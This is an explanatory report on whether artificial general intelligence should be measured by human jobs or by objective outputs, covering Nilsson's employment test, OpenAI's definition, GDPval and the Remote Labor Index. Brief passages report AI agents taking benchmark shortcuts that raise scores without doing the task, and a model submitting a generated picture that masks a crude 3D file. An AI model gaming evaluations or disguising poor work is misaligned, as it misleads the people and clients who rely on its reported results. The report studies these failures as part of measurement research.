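# Should general intelligence be measured by human jobs or by objective outputs?

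## What the two kinds of measure count

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose general capability reaches some stated level, usually a human one. General capability is the ability to succeed at many different kinds of problem, including ones the system was not prepared for. Researchers roughly agree on these definitions but disagree about which level to require and how to test for it, so two people can look at the same machine and differ over whether it is AGI.

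The split goes back to the origin of the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wrote of systems usable wherever "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg coined the term again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, for a book whose definition was based on learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Gubrud's wording refers to roles that humans fill, which the book's definition doesn't mention.

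METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists definitions of general intelligence based on cognitive tasks, on work ("most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter) and on economic effects such as profit or growth. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue that such definitions embody incompatible values, which would explain why more data has not settled the disagreement.

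This report compares job-based and output-based measures of general intelligence. A job-based measure takes its tasks, its standard of success or both from work that people do for pay. An output-based measure records a result in the world, such as money earned or power generated, whether or not the system filled a human role to produce it. A task is one piece of work, a project is a set of tasks delivered together, and a job is a lasting role that bundles tasks with responsibility. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The human baseline is the human performance, time or cost that testers score a system against.

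### A dishwasher and a kitchen porter

In an invented restaurant, a porter spends three hours of an eight-hour shift washing plates, at 200 an hour. The porter spends the other five hours scrubbing pans, hauling deliveries, peeling vegetables, mopping, and dealing with whatever has gone wrong that night. The owner buys a machine that cleans 1,000 plates an hour.

The machine cleans five times as many plates per hour as the porter, so it wins on an output test. It fails a job test, which measures whether it could take over the porter's shift, because plate washing fills only three of the eight hours and the machine can do none of the other work.

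When a restaurant has several porters, a machine can eliminate a porter's job without being able to do all of it. Suppose five porters work a combined 40 hours a night and spend 15 of those hours washing 3,000 plates. A machine washes the same plates in three hours, with one porter loading it. The night now needs 28 hours of human work, which four porters can cover. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) gives a real parallel in the word processor, which never did everything a 1960s secretary did but dramatically changed the scope of secretarial work.

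Still, a dishwasher produces clean plates without being generally intelligent. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, met this problem when trying to define "human-level AI". If it were enough to make something that buyers prefer to the human-made version, many machines would already qualify, which is plainly not what people mean by the phrase. So outputs are evidence of general capability only if they are many and varied, or if a single output takes so many kinds of work that no narrow machine could produce it. Building a factory from bare ground might be enough, and so might an AI maintaining its own infrastructure without people.

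Job-based measures are attractive mainly because jobs already cover some of the breadth of general intelligence. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, points out that people are already paid to do most of what we expect AI to do, from advancing science to conducting cyberattacks. A list of jobs is therefore a useful first draft of a list of human capabilities, even if we would never give some of those jobs to a machine.

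### Five choices behind every score

The designer of either kind of measure has to decide what to count, who judges, which baseline to use, what help and resources to allow, and how long the test runs. Any of these choices can change the dishwasher's result.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggested a list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. But an exam tests only a sample of a job, sometimes an unrepresentative one, so a machine could pass the exam and still do the job badly. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) repeats a remark by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The "Turing-AGI Test", proposed in *how to test for artificial general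 intelligence*, is closer to the job itself. The computer is trained, say as a call centre operator, then takes calls with continuing feedback, and it passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Then somebody has to decide what counts as success, and a chef and a health inspector might judge the same plate by different standards. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer. Only 13.0% used human ratings, and 17.1% used another language model as the judge. Exact matching is cheap and consistent, but it needs a question with a known answer, and much paid work, such as writing a marketing plan or handling a difficult phone call, doesn't have one.

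The choice of baseline matters at least as much. The machine easily beats one porter but loses to six, who together manage 1,200 plates an hour. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any comparison with humans. Designers who do make the comparison choose different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An earlier DeepMind paper, discussed below, compares systems only with adults who already have the relevant skill, which is a much harder standard for tasks such as writing contracts. MIRI noted that probably no single human could pass the exams in its own proposal, which cover a long list of jobs. A machine that passed them all would have outperformed every individual person but only matched the workforce as a whole.

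Machines depend on help to produce results, and a language model gets some of that help from its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. A better harness raises the score of the same model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with that gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people will use, and they want the human comparison group to have the same tools. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) relays the complaint that existing evaluations ignore differences in running cost and supporting software between agents, meaning AI systems that act over many steps.

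A dishwashing machine cleans more plates in an hour than a porter does. But if it breaks down after two weeks because nobody descaled it, it will have cleaned 42,000 plates, while a porter working 300 nights a year cleans 180,000. Speed within the test also matters. In an example from Burnell and colleagues, a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is worth more than one that needs six hours, though some of that difference may come from hardware or the network. METR's working definition of AGI requires expert-level automation of most non-physical work, including complex projects that last months. A machine could excel at ten-minute tasks and still fall well short of that definition.

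### Three meanings of "objective"

People who favour output-based measures often call them objective, and the word covers at least three different properties.

"Objective" can mean that anybody can check the result without using human taste. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes physical goals, such as sending something into space or getting ore out of the ground, that you could explain to an alien, who could then judge whether they had happened. "Objective" can also mean independent of human roles. For example, you can measure a power station's output in megawatts regardless of who used to run it. A third meaning is independent of human ability levels. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in an agent's expected performance across all computable tasks, or some other very broad set, which is a scale you can define without reference to human performance.

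A measure can have one of these properties without the others. Profit ignores human roles but depends heavily on human taste, since buyers decide what to pay for. The written half of a lorry driver's exam has an answer key, so marking it takes no taste, but the exam exists only because the job does. "More plates an hour than a porter" is easy to check and ignores the porter's other duties, but it still uses a human as the standard, while "1,000 plates an hour" does not. So "objective" is not by itself a reason to prefer outputs to jobs. The choice depends on which of the three properties somebody wants, and a carefully marked job test can be independent of taste.

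### Capability and deployment

Capability is what a system could do if people used it, and deployment is what people actually use it to do. The best-known statement of the difference is in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind paper. It reviews nine earlier definitions and draws six principles from them, two of which bear directly on jobs and outputs.

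Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of general intelligence should concern potential. A system qualifies if it can do the required tasks at the required standard, even if nobody has put it to work, because legal, social and ethical obstacles can keep a capable system idle. They also argue that the test tasks should resemble real things that people value, which psychologists call ecological validity. They count social and artistic value as well as economic value, so the tasks need not be anybody's job.

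The paper uses these principles to define levels of AGI. An "Emerging" AGI matches or slightly outperforms an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most such tasks, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging" as of September 2023, a rating that is now out of date. The scale's weak point is that the paper supplies no benchmark and does not specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Morris told Scientific American (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*) that choosing the tasks was still an active area of research.

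Morris and colleagues illustrate the gap between potential and use with DALL-E 2, an image generator. They rated it "Expert" at this narrow task because its pictures were better than most people can draw. They thought it might only be "Competent" in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work.

Both job-based and output-based measures can be used to assess either capability or deployment, as the restaurant example shows.

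| | Capability, in a trial | Deployment, in the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Job-based | Covers 3 of the 8 hours in a porter's shift | One porter's post in five has gone |
| Output-based | Cleans 1,000 plates an hour | Cleaned 3,000 plates last night |

A figure in the right-hand column may be low for many reasons. For example, the machine may be too expensive, or the owner may like her staff. AI Impacts asks whether an AI must be on sale in some particular market, quantity or price range before it counts, and most definitions leave that open. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, employment figures will be a late and imprecise measure of capability. The left-hand column has the opposite problem, because somebody has to infer potential from a trial, and trials leave things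 out (the loader, for instance).

### Whether a test measures what it is named for

Construct validity, an idea from psychology, is the degree to which a test score is evidence for the claim people make with it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that the question of construct validity arises whenever a test stands for a quality that has no direct measure. Reasoning, unlike length, can't be measured directly, so a benchmark called "reasoning" needs an argument that its questions require reasoning.

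Output-based measures have an advantage here, but it is easy to overrate. "Plates per hour" directly supports a claim about plates. But anyone who uses it as a measure of kitchen skill, let alone general capability, has to argue that it reflects that ability, as they would with an exam score.

Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into three parts: a phenomenon, a task that represents it, and a metric. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. A benchmark can fail if the task represents the phenomenon poorly or the metric is a poor measure of performance on the task. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Human exams have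 the same problem when given to machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a given exam score cannot necessarily do what a person with that score could do.

Tests with different names may not measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "knowledge" and "reasoning" were separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not.

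Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked a similar question about economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or work carried out in many steps with software tools. His main sample was 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. The economic scores correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, and they formed no statistical factor of their own. Several factors together predicted a model's economic scores slightly better than a single general score did, though this advantage reversed under some prediction methods. Where using several factors did help, it also helped predict scores on the other eight benchmarks, so the advantage is not evidence that economic work is a separate ability.

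Job-based tests can still add information, because these studies compare how models rank or vary against one another, which shows little about how far any of them is from doing the work. Ten dishwashing machines could rank in the same order on every kitchen test even if none of them could carry in a delivery.

A valid measure can also become less accurate once people try to score well on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If dishwasher makers compete on plates per hour, one of them will shorten the rinse to raise its figure, and the plates will come out soapy. This can happen to benchmarks without anyone cheating. Bean and colleagues explain that when many developers work to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that suit it, and the score becomes a less accurate measure of the ability. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because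 some had seen the originals, or close variants of them, in training. AI agents also often find shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task, and according to Lassiter and Bent, current evaluations seldom detect or penalise them.

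## The employment test and OpenAI's definition

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In a Turing test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person or a machine. One problem is that this rewards imitation. According to *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing tests, needed to fake human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than they needed intelligence.

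Nilsson instead asks, in a passage that appears in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, that AI programs be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He took his examples from America's Job Bank, which *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) describes as a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His sample of 22 includes paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, marriage and family counsellor, and dishwasher.

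A machine that could work as a paralegal, a proofreader and a computer programmer, but could do no other job in the sample, would score 3 out of 22, or about 14%. The plate-washing machine in the restaurant would score nothing, even for "dishwasher", because it does only three of the porter's eight hours of work. Every job counts equally, so a geographer adds as much to the score as a retail salesperson, though there are far more retail salespeople.

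Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of those jobs. But he later accepted a lower threshold. When an interviewer asked him when human-level AI would arrive, he took the question to mean AI that could do around 80% of the jobs at least as well as people.

Nilsson also relaxed the test in another way. MIRI explains that he first required programs to perform the jobs, then decided it was enough that we *could* automate them, partly because many jobs will vanish, as making buggy whips did. The employment test therefore measures capability, so machines could pass it even in a country that kept all its human receptionists. MIRI listed four tests in rising order of difficulty: passing a Turing test, making coffee in a stranger's house, earning a university degree as a robot student,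 and passing the employment test. It adopted the employment test as its working definition in 2013, but expected to choose a new one within 20 years.

Nilsson also argued against passing the test by building a special-purpose system for each job. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quote him favouring "general-purpose, educable systems", which would start with a limited, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities and learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. They give two examples of what he wanted to avoid. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not readily use that skill on anything else. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but moving it to insurance or call-centre work would have taken a lot of reprogramming, plus people to score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to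 performing brain surgery on an employee before each new sort of task.

However, the employment test doesn't check for educability. It counts the jobs that machines can do, so 1,500 separate programs could get the same score as one machine that had learned 1,500 jobs.

### OpenAI's definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered that April, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Estimating that chance requires deciding what would count as success, and each phrase of the definition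 leaves some of this open.

"Highly autonomous" could describe a system that finishes an assigned task without help, or one that can hold down a job, which means noticing what needs doing, choosing what to do next and coping when something goes wrong. Many systems could meet the first standard but not the second. The charter doesn't specify how long a system must work alone or how much a person may check its work. The plural "systems" also leaves it unclear whether one machine has to do all the work.

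"Outperform humans" is a stricter standard than Nilsson's "acceptably", but it's unclear which humans OpenAI meant. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. The result also depends on whether we compare quality, speed or cost. A model might draft a slightly worse contract than a lawyer would, but do it in two minutes for a few pence. And if the lawyer is allowed to use AI too, human performance improves whenever the models do, so the models might never outperform humans.

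Measuring "most economically valuable work" requires a unit. In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, sixty are cashiers, cleaners or packers who earn £20,000 a year. The other forty are specialists, each in a different occupation, who earn £90,000. A machine can do only the three common jobs.

| Way of counting | Share the machine can do |
|---|---|
| Workers | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Occupations | 3 of 43 (7%) |
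| Wages | £1.2 million of £4.8 million (25%) |

The machine can do "most" of the town's work if you count workers, but far from most of it if you count occupations or wages. Wages seem the most natural unit for something called economic value, but the charter doesn't specify a unit. It also doesn't specify whether physical work counts, and excluding it, as METR does in its working definition, would remove the cleaners and packers. "Most" also doesn't have to mean just over half. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls OpenAI suggesting 80% at one point, though he isn't certain.

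In January 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, held that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI, and Ajeya Cotra held that it did not. The wording allows both answers, so two people could agree on everything the model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Someone could defend a yes by taking "autonomous" to mean finishing an assigned task alone, leaving out physical work, and treating a faster and cheaper result as outperforming. Someone who wants the model to hold a job for months without a person choosing and checking its tasks would need far more evidence. Anyone who counts cleaners and roofers has to say no, because a language model can't do physical work.

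Aguilera Briones tried to make this kind of disagreement more systematic by testing one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was tested against five families of definition and one position that rejects yes-or-no verdicts. Only the definitions based on task performance supported it. Under economic definitions, the verdict was "indeterminate" for lack of evidence that machines were substituting for human labour. That is a demanding way to read OpenAI's definition, since a system could outperform people before any employer had bought it. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so other people might score them differently.

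OpenAI has not used one definition consistently. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept AGI as the company's mission but did not define it.

### Why use jobs at all?

One reason to start from jobs, even though such a short definition can give very different answers, is that jobs vary so much. Nilsson's 22 jobs require steady footing on a roof, knowledge of the law, patience with an unhappy couple and the ability to find a fault in a small engine. A researcher inventing a test would probably draw on a narrower range of experience and would be tempted to choose tasks that are easy to mark.

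Payment helps as well, because it shows that somebody outside the laboratory wanted the work done. It is also harder to tune a model to next week's customers than to a benchmark with fixed questions. (This advantage disappears if the tester turns the job into a fixed exam.)

The people who already do a job are also an obvious comparison group for a machine. A tester can hire experienced paralegals, give them the same assignment as the machine and ask other paralegals to compare the results. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, takes roughly this approach. It still matters which paralegals the tester hires, but "reasoning" has no equally obvious comparison group.

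### A separate machine for every job

Marcus objects that someone could replace every human job one at a time, each with its own specialised system. He grants that this would be impressive, but says it would not show the "general" in artificial general intelligence. MIRI imagined something similar, a "Kludge AI" made by combining many of the best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. MIRI objects that the Kludge AI wouldn't necessarily be able to apply what it learned in one field to another. It doesn't object to the unevenness, since individual people are uneven too.

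Marcus's collection qualifies under OpenAI's definition because the definition uses the plural "systems". It also qualifies under Nilsson's scoring rule, although Nilsson preferred educable machines. In his 2008 slides, Nilsson asked whether some combination of separate skills would add up to human-level AI, and left the question open.

Evaluators could easily repair the test by choosing the jobs after the system is finished. They would draw ten at random from the list of 1,500, give the system the training a new recruit would get, and measure how well it does each job. A collection of narrow programs would fail at any job that none of its programs was built for. Adams and colleagues put a similar rule at the top of their requirements for AGI, that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the agent.

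Another reply, which keeps the test unchanged, is that someone has to build the narrow systems and keep building them as new jobs appear. If people do it, then people still have jobs that the machines can't do, and computer programmer is on Nilsson's list. If machines do it, the collection as a whole can handle unfamiliar work, which is general capability even if no single program has it. This reply seems right for a test that covers every job. It doesn't work for OpenAI's definition, which covers only "most" work and so allows human engineers to go on building the narrow systems.

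### Prices and minds

Economic value depends on the market for work, so it is not a property of a mind. If half the porters in a city leave, the wages of the rest will probably rise, even though they are no more intelligent than before. Looking after a toddler is difficult work whether a parent or a nanny does it, but only the nanny's work counts as paid work. Marcus calls the economic definition a retreat from the qualities researchers used to require. His own definition requires a flexible, general intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He is even more critical of the profit-based definition of AGI that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered.

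In a job test, though, pay only decides what goes on the list. Once "paralegal" is there, the tester wants to know whether the machine does a paralegal's work well, and the answer doesn't change if paralegals get a pay cut. People who prefer cognitive criteria also tend to reach for something job-like when they have to make those criteria testable. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis drew up concrete tests for a bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk, and one was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. (Others, such as following the plot and characters of a film, are not anybody's job in particular.)

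This answer works better for Nilsson than for OpenAI. Nilsson counts each job once, whatever it pays. If OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" means most of the wage bill, pay affects how much each job counts as well as which jobs are on the list, and the forty specialists in the invented town account for three-quarters of the general intelligence score. It is hard to see why a theory of minds should weight jobs by pay.

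### Jobs that change during the test

Machines often take over part of a job, which leaves people with a different job. The AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo gives the example of client management, where one person used to handle a few of a company's clients. A system with several AI components now handles huge numbers of them, and even talks with them and promotes other products. He finds that even when a whole task looks automated, people usually take on new subsidiary tasks so that the machine can work. A porter, for example, has to load the dishwasher.

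This makes a rising score hard to interpret. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, studied 1,505 expert reports on how automated work was in 832 types of US job between 1999 and 2019. The 25 most useful job features together accounted for about 55% of the variation in automation, and the same features predicted automation throughout the period. But the jobs changed in ways that made them more suitable for automation. So machines might do a larger fraction of jobs partly because employers have simplified the jobs, with no gain in what the machines can do.

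A tester can deal with some of this by fixing the list, so that a machine in 2030 is tested on a receptionist's job as it was in 2005. The job may no longer exist by then, but it can still measure capability, because the work takes the same skill whether or not anyone is hiring for it. However, a fixed list goes out of date and developers can prepare for it, while a list that changes every year makes scores hard to compare over time. A careful tester would probably want both. If a machine did much better on today's receptionist job than on the 2005 version, that would suggest that changes to the job explained some of its success.

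### A bar that nearly everybody fails

If an AGI must be able to do any job that any human can do, then no human has general intelligence. MIRI called its own version of the test a bit "unfair" for this reason. AI Impacts argues that machines' skills are so uneven that the first machine to match people at every skill would be far better than people at many of them, and would seem "very super-human". It also considers requiring a machine only to be competitive with a human, with some superhuman talents and some gaps, but thinks this standard is hard to define meaningfully.

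Suppose a machine must be able to do half of all jobs to count as generally intelligent. The argument for this bar is that an average person can do an average number of jobs after some training, so a general machine should be able to do as many. A critic will reply that no person has ever been able to do half of all jobs, let alone do them better than the average worker in each. If so, a machine as capable as a person would fail a test that a superintelligence would pass.

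But that depends on whether you count workers or occupations. A quick learner might pick up the cashier's, cleaner's and packer's jobs in a few weeks each, and could then do the jobs of 60 of the town's 100 workers, but only 3 of its 43 occupations. It also depends on whether the test measures what someone can do now or what they could learn. MIRI thinks many unusually skilled people could pass all or nearly all of its vocational exams if they had a whole lifetime to train for each skill. No one has that long, but an AGI that learned much faster and never slept could learn the same skills in a reasonable time.

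There is also a case for keeping the high bar, because most of what excites or frightens people about AGI, such as new medicines or new weapons, is the work of specialists whose jobs most of us couldn't do. The whole workforce is the right comparison for judging when machines could transform science or the economy, even though no individual could meet that standard. But a machine's failure to meet it wouldn't show that the machine lacks general intelligence, just as a geographer's inability to fix an engine doesn't show that the geographer lacks it.

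### Who gets to choose

*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, argues that choosing a definition of AGI is partly a choice of values, and that people other than AI developers should also take part in it. OpenAI's definition gives weight to what customers and employers will pay for. Someone who thinks raising children matters more than selling advertising would define AGI by a different list of tasks, and neither definition would be factually mistaken.

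The choice may also affect what developers build. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) warns that making human-like AI the goal could concentrate power so much that people without it have no way to improve their position. A developer whose target is to "outperform humans" will look for tasks that people already do, and may pass over machines that do things no person could do.

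Aguilera Briones is more concerned with who has authority over the definition. Whoever sets it decides when people can say that AGI has arrived, which can affect company valuations and hasten or delay regulation. The paper proposes auditing a definition by asking who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may revise it. OpenAI does poorly on this audit because it wrote its own definition, is trying to build the systems the definition describes, and names no outside body in its charter to decide when one has met the standard. Aguilera Briones compares this sort of arrangement to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, which might be good but isn't independent.

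Still, once people have agreed on a list of jobs, a comparison group and a way of counting, how much of the work a machine can do is a question of fact rather than values, and answering it requires a trial.

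## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, two groups published trials of AI on paid work and got very different results from similar systems. In GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, experts preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's 39% of the time. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects. Both groups used job-based measures with human judges, so the gap must come from the work they chose, how they ran the models or what they counted as success.

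### How GDPval works

OpenAI chose the work for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) from the top down, starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To identify digital occupations, it had GPT-4o label each occupation's tasks, as listed in the US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on the important and frequent ones. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. These rules count work by wages and leave out physical jobs, which settles two questions that OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves open.

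Experts with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on work they had done. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The manager gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, looks up the World Health Organization standards that apply, and delivers an Excel file. Other experts checked every task at least three times. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less.

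To score a model, OpenAI gives another expert in the same occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and asks them to rank the deliverables. A comparison takes over an hour. At launch, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close or partly a matter of taste.

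Claude Opus 4.1 did best when GDPval launched, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables better than or as good as the expert's. If a second, equally skilled professional redid all the work, graders should prefer the second version about half the time. A score near 50% therefore means rough parity with the experts, not that the model could do half the tasks. If ties count as successes, parity is somewhat above 50%.

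### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected projects that freelancers had already completed. They started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork and dropped any that would be hard to test. Local photography has to be done in person, search engine optimisation takes a long time to show results, and back-end software is hard to inspect in a web browser. They advertised in the remaining 43 categories and paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After removing incomplete or unsuitable projects and adding a few from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

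Each project includes the brief, the input files, the freelancer's deliverable, and the hours and price the freelancer reported. Projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. One public example requires a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. A person took 60 hours to complete it. Another requires an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a specific list of instruments.

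Three judges compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and "would be accepted by a reasonable client". Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but when nearly every project fails, judges will agree often even if they can't tell good work from bad. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues partly dealt with this by auditing every deliverable that judges had marked as a success, though this couldn't reveal good work that the judges had wrongly rejected.

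Manus, the best agent at launch, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, about 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average. The agents did best at jobs such as separating vocals from a music track, making logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. They often failed in basic ways. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

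### Scores in 2026

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than eight months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The same three models lead Scale AI's leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which lists no newer model.

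Better harnesses probably account for some of this. According to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the earliest agents had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each deliverable until the first had fixed it. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, against $50 for the other two, because it costs more to run. Humans charged $200 or less for half the projects in the index.

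Brand and Burnham reported that the top GDPval score in February 2026 was 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro with 60% wins and 14% ties. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, has since reported that the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 took 24 and 60 turns per GDPval task, respectively. But according to Brand and Burnham, the AI judge in the company's version of the benchmark compares models only with one another, not with the human's work. Its results therefore show which model is ahead, but not how any of them compares with a professional.

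An AI judge is also likely to be too generous. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier AI models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times what human judges gave it, although it ranked the models in almost the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture of the room that it had made with an image generator. A judge can catch the fake only by opening the 3D file and inspecting it, which AI judges cannot yet do reliably.

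### Why the same models score so differently

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Experts wrote tasks based on their jobs | Freelancers sold past projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical output | Text and office files | Video, images, audio and 3D models |
| What the judge decides | Which deliverable is better | Whether it matches the freelancer's and a client would accept it |
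| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the model all the background it needs, so this can't explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. The background does help. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This better explains the gap between either benchmark and an office job, where nobody gives an employee a complete brief and exactly the right files.

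A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, suggests that models do worse in a messier setting. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and take experts about two hours, but the model has to find what it needs among files from unrelated projects. The top score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%, even though the tasks were shorter than GDPval's. The setting may not explain the whole gap, because the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

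Length looks like a more promising explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. The average Remote Labor Index project takes a person about four times as long as the average GDPval task, and within GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. However, when the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken a person, the models' success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The center therefore declined to calculate a time horizon, the length of task a model can usually complete. The models failed at some jobs that are quick for people, such as transcribing music, but took only a few minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours.

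The form of the output probably matters most. Judges of the Remote Labor Index need to be able to see or hear the result, so the selection of projects favours animation, product design and architecture. Language models are much better at text than at video or 3D geometry, and they have trouble checking visual work. They also had to use free substitutes for professional programs such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux desktops in the test. Models had some of the same trouble with GDPval's simpler files. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares until OpenAI told it to convert its work to images and inspect them. That and other instructions in the same prompt raised its win rate by five percentage points.

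GDPval's standard is often harder to meet than the Remote Labor Index's. A deliverable in the Remote Labor Index has to satisfy a client, while one in GDPval has to beat an expert's, so perfectly usable work loses if the expert's is better. OpenAI asked new experts to review the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost. They rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so if those ratings were typical, fewer than one in five of its deliverables were unfit for use. Scoring GDPval by acceptability would therefore have raised GPT-5's result to over 80% and widened the gap between the two benchmarks' results.

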